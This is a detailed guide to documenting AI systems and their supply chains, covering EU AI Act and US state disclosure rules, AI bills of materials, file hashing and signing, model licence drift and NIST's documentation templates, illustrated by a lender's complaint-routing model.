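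The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers a type of system as well as individual copies, so a vendor that sold its first copy of a loan scorer in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without a technical file.

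This weakens the Act considerably for buyers, because an old system may come with no instructions under Article 13 while a newer competitor has full ones. It also gives vendors a reason not to change a system's design. It is less clear whether retraining a credit-scoring system on new loans would count as a significant change, so a buyer should ask for the vendor's view.

### What developers of general-purpose models must document

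The rules for general-purpose models already apply. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

The documentation for authorities is the most detailed. Its minimum contents, reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, include the training methods, the main design choices and assumptions, the amount of data and how the developer obtained it, checks for unsuitable or biased data, and the computing resources and energy used. Developers provide it when the AI Office asks, rather than routinely.

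Companies that build on the model get a shorter list, set out in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. It covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence, acceptable uses, input and output formats, and the tools needed to integrate it. It requires information about the type, origin and curation of the training data, but not about its amount, selection or checks for bias, and it does not mention test results. A company that wanted test results would have to rely on Article 53, which requires the information to give downstream companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

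Annex XI requires a detailed description of evaluation methods and results only from developers of models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could affect public safety or society. Their developers must also describe their adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. For other models, Article 53 requires the file for authorities to include evaluation results, but Annex XI does not specify what those results should contain.

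The summary of training data is public. In the Commission's template, issued in July 2025, the developer names the main public datasets, describes private data in broad terms, and describes any user data and synthetic data (data that another model generated). For text collected from the web, the developer lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

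The lender could search this list for the consumer forum where some borrowers may have posted their complaint letters. If the forum is listed, that would be a good reason to test the router on newer letters, which the base model cannot have seen. The forum could be missing from the list and still be in the training data, because the developer did not have to list 90% of the domains.

### The Model Documentation Form

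The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and includes a form for meeting these duties. Under its transparency chapter, signatories commit to documenting all the information listed in the form when they put a model on the market, whether or not they use the form. They also commit to updating the documentation when the facts change and keeping earlier versions until ten years after the model's release.

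Boxes beside each item show whom it is for:

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier general-purpose models from which the developer made this one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |
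| Evidence that a file is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training steps, design choices and reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type of data and broad source, such as web crawling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cleaning and processing of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | At least two significant figures | At least one | No |
| Checks for unsuitable or biased data | Yes | Yes | No |
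| Computation used in training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |

The developer trained the lender's base model on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. The AI Office could obtain that figure, a national authority could receive it rounded to 2 × 10¹³, and the lender would not be entitled to any figure. In this example, the developer had published the number anyway, as many do.

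Some of these choices are hard to justify. Evidence of authenticity is usually a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The lender needs the hash more than any authority does, because the lender has to know whether it downloaded the real model. A hash reveals nothing about how the developer trained the model, so sharing it would not expose a trade secret.

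The form also leaves little room for detail. It recommends 20 words on the model's architecture, 200 on the reasons for training decisions and 400 on the training process. Developers describe the origin of the data mostly by ticking boxes, such as "web crawling" and "user data". The form has no field for test results, so a developer could complete it without reporting how often its model was wrong.

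Signatories make the downstream items available without waiting for a request. They also publish a contact address and, normally within 14 days, provide further information that a downstream company needs to understand the model or comply with the Act. A request from an authority must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary for the authority's work.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have all released widely used downloadable models, are not on the list. Companies that did not sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them. The AI Office can still find a signatory at fault, because signing is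 not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### What the lender can ask the base model's developer

The lender qualifies as a downstream provider because it built the router and put it into service. Its fine-tuning was far too small to make it the provider of a new general-purpose model. What it can demand depends mainly on the base model's licence.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to prepare documentation for authorities and downstream companies. To qualify, a developer must let people use, modify and distribute the model freely, and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. A model that is free to download but whose licence forbids commercial use, for instance, should not qualify.

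Models with systemic risk never get the exemption, but the lender's base model was trained with too little computation for the Act to presume such risk. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²³ operations. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, about 16 times as many.

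If the developer is exempt, the lender can read the training-data summary and whatever else is public, but has no right under Article 53 to more. The authorities may not get much more either, because the developer had no duty to prepare the fuller file. The argument for the exemption is that anyone can test an open model, and that heavy paperwork might stop small research groups from releasing one. But testing cannot recover the history of the training data, and the exemption removes the duty to record that history in detail for open models, which companies can adopt without speaking to the developer.

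If the developer is not exempt, the lender should send it specific questions, such as how the model performs on long letters, which languages the developer tested, what weaknesses it knows about, and whether the training data included consumer complaints. The developer could not easily deny that the first three concern the model's capabilities and limitations, but it might refuse to answer the fourth on the grounds that the answer is a trade secret. The developer might also have more time than the lender expects. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

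A company that gets no answer from the model's developer can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to any provider whose system is built on such a model. The lender would have to identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give reasons for its complaint, preferably with evidence. It could attach a dated copy of its questions and any reply from the developer.

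### Enforcement by the AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, request access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's global annual turnover. The European Commission said shortly before the change that discussions with developers about compliance would remain its "first tool of choice", and that it would use the formal powers where those discussions were not enough.

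There appear to have been no fines or recalls under these powers so far. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, so this is weak evidence of how strict the AI Office will be. The Office's published account of the discussions focuses on systemic risks from the most advanced models, so a small lender's complaint about missing test results for a 7-billion-parameter model may have to wait.

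### State laws in the US

California's Assembly Bill 2013 is the US law most directly relevant to companies that depend on other people's models. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI available to the public in California to post a high-level summary of their training data. The law covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The summary must address twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when it was collected.

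The California law applies whether or not the developer charges for its system, and it has no exemption for open-source models. The lender may therefore learn things from the California summary that EU law lets an exempt developer withhold. The lender does not have to publish a summary for its router, because the public cannot use the router. The law is weak in that it requires little detail. A developer can describe its sources as "publicly available web pages", and the lender would learn little from that.

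California's Senate Bill 53, also in force since 1 January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks from "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish a report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The lender's base model was trained with less than a hundredth of the computation needed for the law to apply.

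New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has a similar purpose. Amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's law and set it to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Like Senate Bill 53, it will not give the lender any documents about its base model.

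Colorado's 2024 AI act was closer to the EU's rules for high-risk systems. It would have required developers to document the training data, limits and tests of systems used in important decisions, such as lending, and required deployers to write impact assessments. The legislature delayed the act's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Developers will still have to give deployers documentation on intended uses, categories of training data and known limits, but deployers will no longer have to write impact assessments. The lender's router would probably fall outside both versions, because it does not help decide who gets a loan.

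The federal government has opposed several such laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he criticised Colorado's act by name in the order. The department joined a lawsuit by xAI against that act in April 2026, shortly before the state replaced it. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a company has to comply until Congress overrides the law or a court blocks it. Because these laws change often, companies should check the current text before relying on any summary.

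### A legal defence for following NIST's framework

Under Colorado's original act, a company accused of a violation could have defended itself by showing that it had found and corrected the violation, and that it followed the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The 2026 replacement dropped this defence along with most of the duties it related to.

Texas has a similar defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain intentional misuses of AI, such as unlawful discrimination. A company that substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework can avoid liability for a violation, but only if it discovered the violation through its own internal review.

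The act does not define "substantially complies", and not all of the profile's suggestions suit every company. Dated test results and minutes of its reviews would support the lender's case much better than a policy that mentions NIST. The Texas attorney general can also demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, performance measures and known limits, so a company without records may struggle well before it can argue a defence.

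The EU's equivalent of this defence depends on meeting European technical standards rather than following NIST. A company that meets the standards will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because these standards were late.

### Trade secrets

Developers object that detailed disclosure would give away what makes their models good. Much of a language model's quality comes from which texts its developer chose, how it cleaned them and in what proportions it mixed them. A competitor that learned this could skip months of expensive experiments. Developers also want to avoid disclosure because a precise list of sources would help copyright owners sue them.

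xAI brought this objection to court in December 2025, arguing that Assembly Bill 2013 unconstitutionally took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but xAI had not shown that its own datasets, or its way of cleaning them, differed from its competitors'. The decision was preliminary and leaves room for a developer with better evidence to succeed.

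The EU requires different levels of detail for different readers. The public gets a summary, downstream companies get what they need to use the model, and authorities can get the rest under a duty of confidentiality. Confidential disclosure to authorities addresses the objection about competitors fairly well, because regulators do not sell competing models. It may also produce franker records than publication would, since developers have less reason to write vaguely.

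This arrangement works less well for the lender, which makes decisions about the model every day without the parts of the documentation that would help it most. Confidential documentation protects borrowers only if an authority asks for it, understands it and acts on it. Authorities may ask only for what is strictly necessary to their work, and nobody has to check an ordinary model's documentation before its release.

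The EU could have required developers to give downstream companies more information. The Act's confidentiality rules already cover what these companies receive, though a developer with thousands of customers would find a leak hard to trace. That risk is a good reason to withhold the exact mixture of training data, but not test results, known weaknesses or the hash of a file. The lender needs these to judge whether the model is safe to use, and they would help a competitor very little.

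## Listing the models in use and tracing what they depend on

In Govern 1.6, NIST calls for an inventory of AI systems but does not prescribe how to compile one. A practical order is to find the AI in use, name an owner for each system, rank the systems by the harm they could do, and then trace the important ones back to the models, datasets, software libraries and services they depend on.

### Finding, owning and ranking systems

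The lender will find its own projects easily, since someone had to request money or a server for them. AI inside bought software is harder to spot, especially when the vendor adds it in an update. The lender should check invoices, staff expense claims, release notes and any network logs that show traffic to AI services. It should also ask each software vendor whether the product contains a machine learning model, who made the model and where customers' data goes.

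Programmers can search the company's code for the names of known models, but finding a name doesn't prove that the program uses the model. For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) ran such a search on the code-sharing site GitHub and then checked whether each program loaded the model. In about 14% of the projects that mentioned a model, they found no code that loaded it. Some of these projects probably named the model only in a comment.

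Each system needs an owner, one named person who can explain what it is for and has the authority to switch it off. For bought software, the owner should usually be the head of the team that uses it, because the IT department may have installed it without knowing what it is used for.

Suppose the lender's search turns up a feature in its recruitment software that scores job applicants, which no manager had known about. A first ranking might look like this:

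| Rank | System | Owner | Worst likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applicant scoring in the recruitment software | Head of personnel | The lender rejects good applicants unfairly, and nobody notices |
| 2 | Complaint router | Complaints manager | A customer loses savings while a report of fraud waits in the wrong department |
| 3 | Account-number filter | Data protection officer | Staff see account numbers they have no right to see |
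| 4 | Writing assistant in the email program | Head of customer service | A customer receives a wrong figure |

The applicant scoring comes first, even though the lender built the router and thinks about it most. The scoring affects people's livelihoods, its mistakes are hard to see, and the EU AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

The lender then traces the systems in order of rank. It lists each system's direct inputs, asks what those depend on, and continues until a supplier will not answer or the answer would not change any decision. For the applicant scoring, tracing may end at once if the vendor refuses to name its model. For the router, the lender finds six components: the base model, the base model's training data, the lender's own letters, the filter, the software library used for fine-tuning, and the test set.

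### What an AI bill of materials contains

Programmers already keep lists like this for ordinary software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes a software bill of materials as a nested inventory, in which each component can have its own list of components. The main benefit is speed, because when researchers find a security fault in one version of a library, a company with machine-readable lists can find every affected program with a single search. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from other countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaced a US list of minimum contents from 2021.

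An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the ordinary software list. Cyber agencies from the G7 countries published minimum elements for one in May (G7, 2026). According to TechInformed, they sorted these elements into seven groups: the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that the AI elements supplement the software list, so the lender would need both. The agencies also considered a field for how autonomously a system acts, but left it out because countries may deal with autonomy in different ways.

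Two formats dominate. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Both began as formats for ordinary software and later added AI:

| What the lender wants to record | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| The router | An "AI package", with fields for training, limits and test metrics | A component of type "machine-learning-model", with an attached model card |
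| The 40,000 letters | A "dataset package", with fields for size, collection and known bias | A component of type "data" |
| The router learned from the letters | A link labelled "trained on" | A reference to the dataset in the model card |
| The router came from the base model | A link labelled "descendant of" | An "ancestor" in the component's pedigree |

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) criticises both formats for treating datasets as static files, with no way to show whether a developer used one for training or testing. This applies less to SPDX 3.0, which has separate links for training and testing data. The paper's stronger criticism is that neither format provides a way to verify what is entered. The lender could enter "trained on letters, version 3" when the router had learned from version 2, and nothing in the file would reveal the mistake.

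### How a hash ties an entry to a file

To prove which file it is running, the lender needs the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An entry such as "base model, version 2" is not enough. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

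The lender's base model takes up about 14 gigabytes if each of its 7 billion parameters occupies two bytes, and it probably comes as several files. The lender calculates a hash for each file, compares it with the one the developer published, and records the hash in the list. Before retraining the router next year, it calculates the hashes again to check that it is starting from the same model. The lender also records a hash for the dataset of letters. If it deletes a letter at a customer's request, the dataset's hash changes and the list needs a new entry.

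A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file, but not that the file is safe or the model accurate. An attacker who replaces a model on a download page may also be able to replace the hash beside it. To guard against this, the developer can digitally sign the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The attacker cannot produce a valid signature without stealing the private key.

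None of this works for the filter, because the lender has no file to hash and has to accept whatever version number the vendor gives it.

### Signing the record during training

Suppose the lender compiles its bill of materials a month after training the router. It hashes the router and the folder of letters and signs both hashes. The signature shows who made the record and that the files have not changed since, but not that the router was trained on those letters. The training team may have used an older folder, and an honest employee could sign the wrong one without noticing.

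A record made during training can close this gap. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that trains models and documents the process. Users upload their data, a starting model and settings, but cannot run their own code. The platform hashes these inputs, trains the model, hashes the results and signs a CycloneDX record linking the inputs to the results. A buyer can later check whether a model or dataset matches the record. In tests of small jobs on one computer, producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Hashing a 14-gigabyte model would take longer, but still very little time compared with fine-tuning it.

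The security makes the platform less flexible. It supports only a few ready-made kinds of training on tables and images, so the lender could not use it to fine-tune a language model. It also cannot detect poisoned data, so if a poisoned dataset is correctly formatted, the platform will train on it and sign an accurate record of the training. Buyers also have to trust whoever runs the platform, so Vandendriessche and colleagues want a neutral third party to run it.

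Safronov and colleagues' TAIBOM framework applies a similar idea to work spread over several organisations. It has signed entries for the training data, the training code, the settings, the trained parameters and the finished system, and each entry links to the ones it came from. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, companies could follow the links to every model trained on it. Safronov and colleagues compared their design with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards in four scenarios, such as tracing a security fault, but did not measure how well it worked in any of them. They have yet to work out how to withdraw signatures from a compromised component. They also warn that "trusted" does not mean "secure", because the scheme relies on signers being honest and competent.

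The lender can get much of the benefit with a short script that hashes the base model and the letters immediately before fine-tuning, hashes the router immediately afterwards, and saves the hashes where the training team cannot edit them. This record covers only the lender's fine-tuning. Only the base model's developer could have made such a record for the original training.

### How complete are bills of materials for public models?

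In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (July 2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman measured how much of a bill of materials a program can fill in from a model's public page. They collected 2.94 million model records from Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the total. For each one, they ran OWASP's generator, which reads the model's page and produces a CycloneDX file.

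The generator also scores the result out of 100. It gives up to 20 points each for required fields, metadata and basic facts about the model, up to 30 for model-card information, and up to 10 for links to outside sources. It then deducts between 5% and 25% if too many important fields are missing. The models scored between 46.6 and 68.7, with an average of 54.3.

These scores look better than they should. The required fields are the name and version of the format, a serial number and the version of the document, all of which the generator can supply itself. Every model therefore received the full 20 points, however little its developer had written. The results for individual fields are more informative:

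| Field | Models with an entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to the code's version history | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use, test metrics, ethical considerations | 0% |

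Almost every model had a "description" entry, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions, or 0.2%, contained more than placeholder text. A program that checks only whether a field is empty would have passed nearly all of them.

The zeros in the last row probably appear because the generator failed to find the text or put it elsewhere. Intended use is a standard heading of a model card, and it is hard to believe that none of these developers filled it in. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limits may affect which fields appear. Their study therefore shows what a buyer gets from this program, and probably understates what developers have published. The result is still useful because a company with hundreds of models will not read every page by hand.

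Models that were well documented in one area tended to be well documented in others. Among those with both a research paper and a named dataset, 49% had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 7% of those with neither. A buyer short of time could treat a missing paper and dataset as an early warning of other gaps in the documentation.

### Why the lender's 75% is misleading

The lender compiles its own list for the router, with four fields for each of the six components:

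| Component | Supplier | Version or hash | Licence | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base model's training data | No | No | No | No |
| The lender's letters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filter | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Software library | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The lender has filled 18 of the 24 entries, so its coverage is 75%. A manager who sees only this percentage might assume that the record is mostly finished.

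The percentage counts all entries equally, although the licence of the lender's own test set matters far less than the origin of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the base model. It also includes the lender's own letters and test set, which the lender documented without difficulty and which account for 8 of the 18 filled entries. For the four components that came from outside, coverage is 10 out of 16, or 63%.

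The gaps are also in the worst places. All four entries for the training data are missing, so the lender cannot tell whether the data included the consumer forum where borrowers posted their letters, or text that the developer had no right to use. The filter's version and documentation are missing too, so if account numbers start getting through, the lender cannot tell whether the vendor has changed anything. Six gaps spread across the library, the letters and the test set would give the same score but cause much less trouble.

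The lender could raise the score without learning anything. If it deleted the row for the training data, coverage would rise to 18 out of 20, or 90%. If it instead listed 29 more software libraries, whose details a program can fill in automatically, coverage would rise to 134 out of 140, or 96%.

A short list of gaps, with the most serious first, would be more useful to the manager. The lender can ask the vendor for the filter's version and documentation. Until the vendor answers, the lender can run the same 50 test letters through the filter every week and record any change in the results. It probably cannot fill in the row for the training data, which is one more reason to test the router on newer letters.

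### Finding a model's ancestors

The lender knows its base model because it downloaded the file itself. Tracing is harder for a company that downloads a model someone else has already adapted. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models that are two or more steps away from the original. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) show a family tree in which a single IBM model has 146 descendants over five generations.

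Hugging Face has a field for the base model, and uploaders often name it in the text of the model card too. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how often the base model could be identified from the text alone. A simple program that searched the cards for model names found the correct base model in 54.3% of 2,055 cases, almost always as the first model mentioned. The test could include only models whose base is known, so the success rate may be lower for other models.

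Even when the parent model is known, the record often omits how it was modified. An uploader may have fine-tuned the parent, merged it with another model, or compressed it by storing its parameters less precisely, and each can change its behaviour differently. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* reports that, across 317,133 language models, more than half of the entries for licence and method of adaptation were empty.

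In the same study, the researchers tried to fill the gaps using each model's configuration file, which uploaders rarely leave out because software needs it to load the model. Adapted models tend to lose general settings for generating text and gain settings specific to their new task. The researchers trained a program on these patterns and on the model's tags, which increased the number of chains in which they could trace the method of adaptation from 31,795 to 131,788. The program's results are predictions that nobody has confirmed with the uploaders. A company that uses such a tool should mark the results as inferred, so that nobody mistakes them for the uploader's account.

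### Licences that change on the way down

Leaving earlier models out of the record also creates a legal risk, because a model's licence may depend on theirs. Suppose the lender had chosen a model that a stranger had fine-tuned on customer service letters. The stranger labelled it Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use, but the original model's licence forbids it. The stranger cannot give the lender commercial rights that the original developer did not grant.

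Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found different licences in 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who passes on an adapted version to include Google's terms, yet when that licence changed, it was most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't contain those terms. Some licences let people add their own terms, so not every change breaks a licence, but dropping a restriction is much harder to justify.

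Programmers drop more licence restrictions when they build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. This may overstate the number of violations, because programmers can license their own code as they like if they also pass on the model's terms. The paper's prototype checker could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts it found in applications, so most of them seem to come from carelessness and would be easy to fix.

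A model with a correct licence label may still lack the documents the licence requires. Permissive licences require people who redistribute a work to include the licence text and the copyright notice. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues looked for both in 4,077 models with permissive labels. They found the licence text for only 4.2% of the models, and both documents for 3.2%. Of the applications built on models with both, only 5.75% kept the notice. But 74.2% of the applications had complete documents for their own code, so programmers evidently know how to include them.

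Jewitt and colleagues argue that using such a model may fall outside its licence. The risk is probably small when the developer labelled its own work, since it would struggle to sue someone for relying on the label. The risk is greater when the model contains other people's work, because those people never agreed to have their notices left out.

The lender should save the licence text on the day it downloads a model, along with the name and licence of every ancestor it can find. It should also check for rules on use, which an entry that reads only "open licence" would leave out. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), about a fifth of the 500 leading downloadable models come with such rules, either in a custom licence or in a separate policy.

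### What a list cannot show, and whether it is worth the cost

A bill of materials does not describe how components behave or how they affect one another. The lender's list would be the same whether the router sent 91% or 60% of letters to the right department. Suppose the vendor then changes the filter to replace account numbers with a row of Xs instead of deleting them. The router never saw such rows in training and starts sending those letters to the wrong department. The list would not show this problem even if every entry were correct.

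Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory came to a similar view after three pilot projects. In the first, described in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed a detailed bill of materials with ten categories. In the second, they tried it on the laboratory's internal AI platform and filled it in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many entries required facts that Meta had not published or nobody could verify, and filling in the forms by hand took too much work to continue on a larger scale. They recommended giving a source and a confidence level for each entry, and accepting "undisclosed by publisher" as an answer.

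For the third pilot, called AIRS, Nathanson and colleagues turned to automatic checks. Their software rejected a model file after they altered one byte, because the file's hash no longer matched. Checking behaviour was harder. A test of whether a model had already seen certain texts scored 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and it used only 30 examples. They say such tests should only flag models for closer examination.

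Critics of bills of materials also object to the work of keeping them up to date. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a survey in which only about half of respondents were familiar with software bills of materials, and they name manual upkeep as a serious obstacle. Automation also causes problems. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, note that programs that generate these lists often give different results for the same software. Trent (2026), in *SBOMs Under Pressure*, adds that AI coding assistants insert code and dependencies that never reach the list. Yet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many digital products to produce such lists from 11 December 2027.

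Supporters see a list as only a first step. In *Software Transparency Is Changing*, Schleifer (2026) interviewed Allan Friedman, a pioneer of software bills of materials, about why people need more than knowledge of what is inside software. Automation may reduce the work involved. Radanliev and colleagues report that their automatic system reduced manual oversight by 63%, although they tested it in a single simulated research environment.

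The effort required depends mostly on how far an organisation traces its dependencies. The lender could probably compile its six-component list in a day or two, and the list would be worth that effort the first time somebody reported a fault in the base model or the library. Tracing every website behind the base model's training data would take far longer, if it were possible at all, and would hardly change how the lender uses the router. The lender would do better to spend that time on the applicant scoring, starting by writing to the vendor to ask which model it uses.

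## Recording training data, assumptions and test results

A bill of materials shows that the lender fine-tuned its router on 40,000 letters, but not which letters these were, what the lender assumed when it chose them, or how well the router works. That information belongs in fuller records. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which NIST published in July 2026 as NIST AI 300-1, provides draft templates for two of them, one for datasets and one for models, and advice on how to organise the writing. The templates are meant for public documents, and Amironesei and Dunietz expect internal records to be more thorough. The lender has no reason to publish anything about its router, but it can use the same headings for its own files.

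### NIST's templates

The templates are still a draft. NIST invited comments until 16 September 2026 and may make the next revision final. It will then give the text to the committee that represents the United States in ISO's work on AI, and other countries may change the text during that work. Using the templates is voluntary, and words such as "shall" only state what a document must contain for its writer to claim that it conforms.

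The dataset template has seven fields and the model template has eight. Amironesei and Dunietz also provide a "default profile" for each, a more detailed and somewhat stricter version meant to suit most organisations:

| Field | Dataset: base template | Dataset: default profile | Model: base template | Model: default profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors (name, version, maker) | Required | Required | Required | Required |
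| Intended use | Optional | Recommended in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required in some cases | Optional | Required in some cases |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Required | – | – |
| Design | – | – | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | – | – | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Required in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
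| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance (the policies and reviews the maker followed) | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

The base templates require only identifying information. The lender could write "Complaint router, version 3, released 14 October 2026" and claim conformity without describing training or tests. In September 2025, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) had asked reviewers which parts should be required, recommended or merely suggested. Amironesei and Dunietz made most fields optional so that the templates would work for every kind of organisation and model.

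Profiles, which anyone may write, can add stricter rules. A profile can make an optional field required, but it can't make a required field optional. The default dataset profile requires a description of what the data contains and how the maker built the dataset, plus evidence of quality if the dataset has a defined purpose. The default model profile is weaker. It only recommends training and evaluation details, so a model document with no test results still conforms.

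The default model profile also makes lineage (a record of the model's ancestors) and a cryptographic signature optional, though both matter a great deal to anyone who builds on other people's models. A bank writing its own profile for suppliers would benefit from requiring both, along with test results.

Neither template covers a whole system. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, which leaves out the lender's account-number filter and the rule that sends doubtful letters to a clerk. They say that documentation of systems is less mature, and that NIST found no principled way to include some surrounding components and exclude others. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) give some support to the point about maturity in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil society organisation. They reviewed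 37 proposed methods of documenting AI. Eight deal mainly with systems, and the review lists no study with practitioners for any of those eight.

The gap is still a problem because components can behave differently once they are connected. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates that cover a system from design to monitoring after launch and are designed to meet the EU AI Act's rules on technical documentation. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop in which a development team planned how to meet the same rules. For technical documentation, the team decided to draw system architecture diagrams, consolidate existing documents, and assign an owner.

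The lender could start with a single page showing how a letter passes from the scanner to the filter, then the router, then a department or a clerk, with the version of each component and the name of the person responsible.

### Training data

A data record should let a reader judge whether the data suits the purpose without seeing the data. The lender's might contain:

| What to record | Entry for the router's letters |
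|---|---|
| Source | Borrowers' letters and web complaints, from the complaints database on 12 January 2026 |
| Dates | January 2023 to December 2025 |
| Rights | The privacy notice covers use for improving complaint handling; the legal team confirmed this on 20 January; no sharing outside the company |
| Filtering | Started with 48,200 letters. Removed 3,100 duplicates, 1,900 letters not in English and 1,200 unreadable scans. Kept 2,000 of the remaining 42,000 for testing |
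| Known gaps | No complaints made by phone; no letters about mortgages, which the lender did not sell |
| Personal data | Software removed names and account numbers. In a check of 400 letters, 6 still contained a name |
| Overlap with test data | Compared every test letter with the training letters; results in the test record |

The counts under "Filtering" are more useful than a sentence such as "We cleaned the data". They show, for instance, that the router was trained without any letters in Spanish, which will matter if the lender opens a branch where many customers write in Spanish.

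The entry on personal data shows why the lender should record its checks as well as its conclusions. Six letters in 400 is 1.5%, which suggests about 600 of the 40,000 training letters still contain a name. The default dataset profile requires a description of personal information only if the dataset "is known to" include some. An organisation that never checked would therefore have nothing to report, and its record would look better than the lender's.

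Overlap between the training and test letters can inflate a test score, and it takes more work to detect. Removing exact duplicates does not prevent it, because firms that handle complaints for a fee send nearly the same letter for hundreds of customers. The lender can search for long runs of words that a test letter shares with a training letter. Suppose it tests the router on 500 letters and finds 18 near copies of training letters, all of which the router classified correctly. The score is 465 out of 500 (93%) with those letters and 447 out of 482 (92.7%) without them, so the overlap made little difference.

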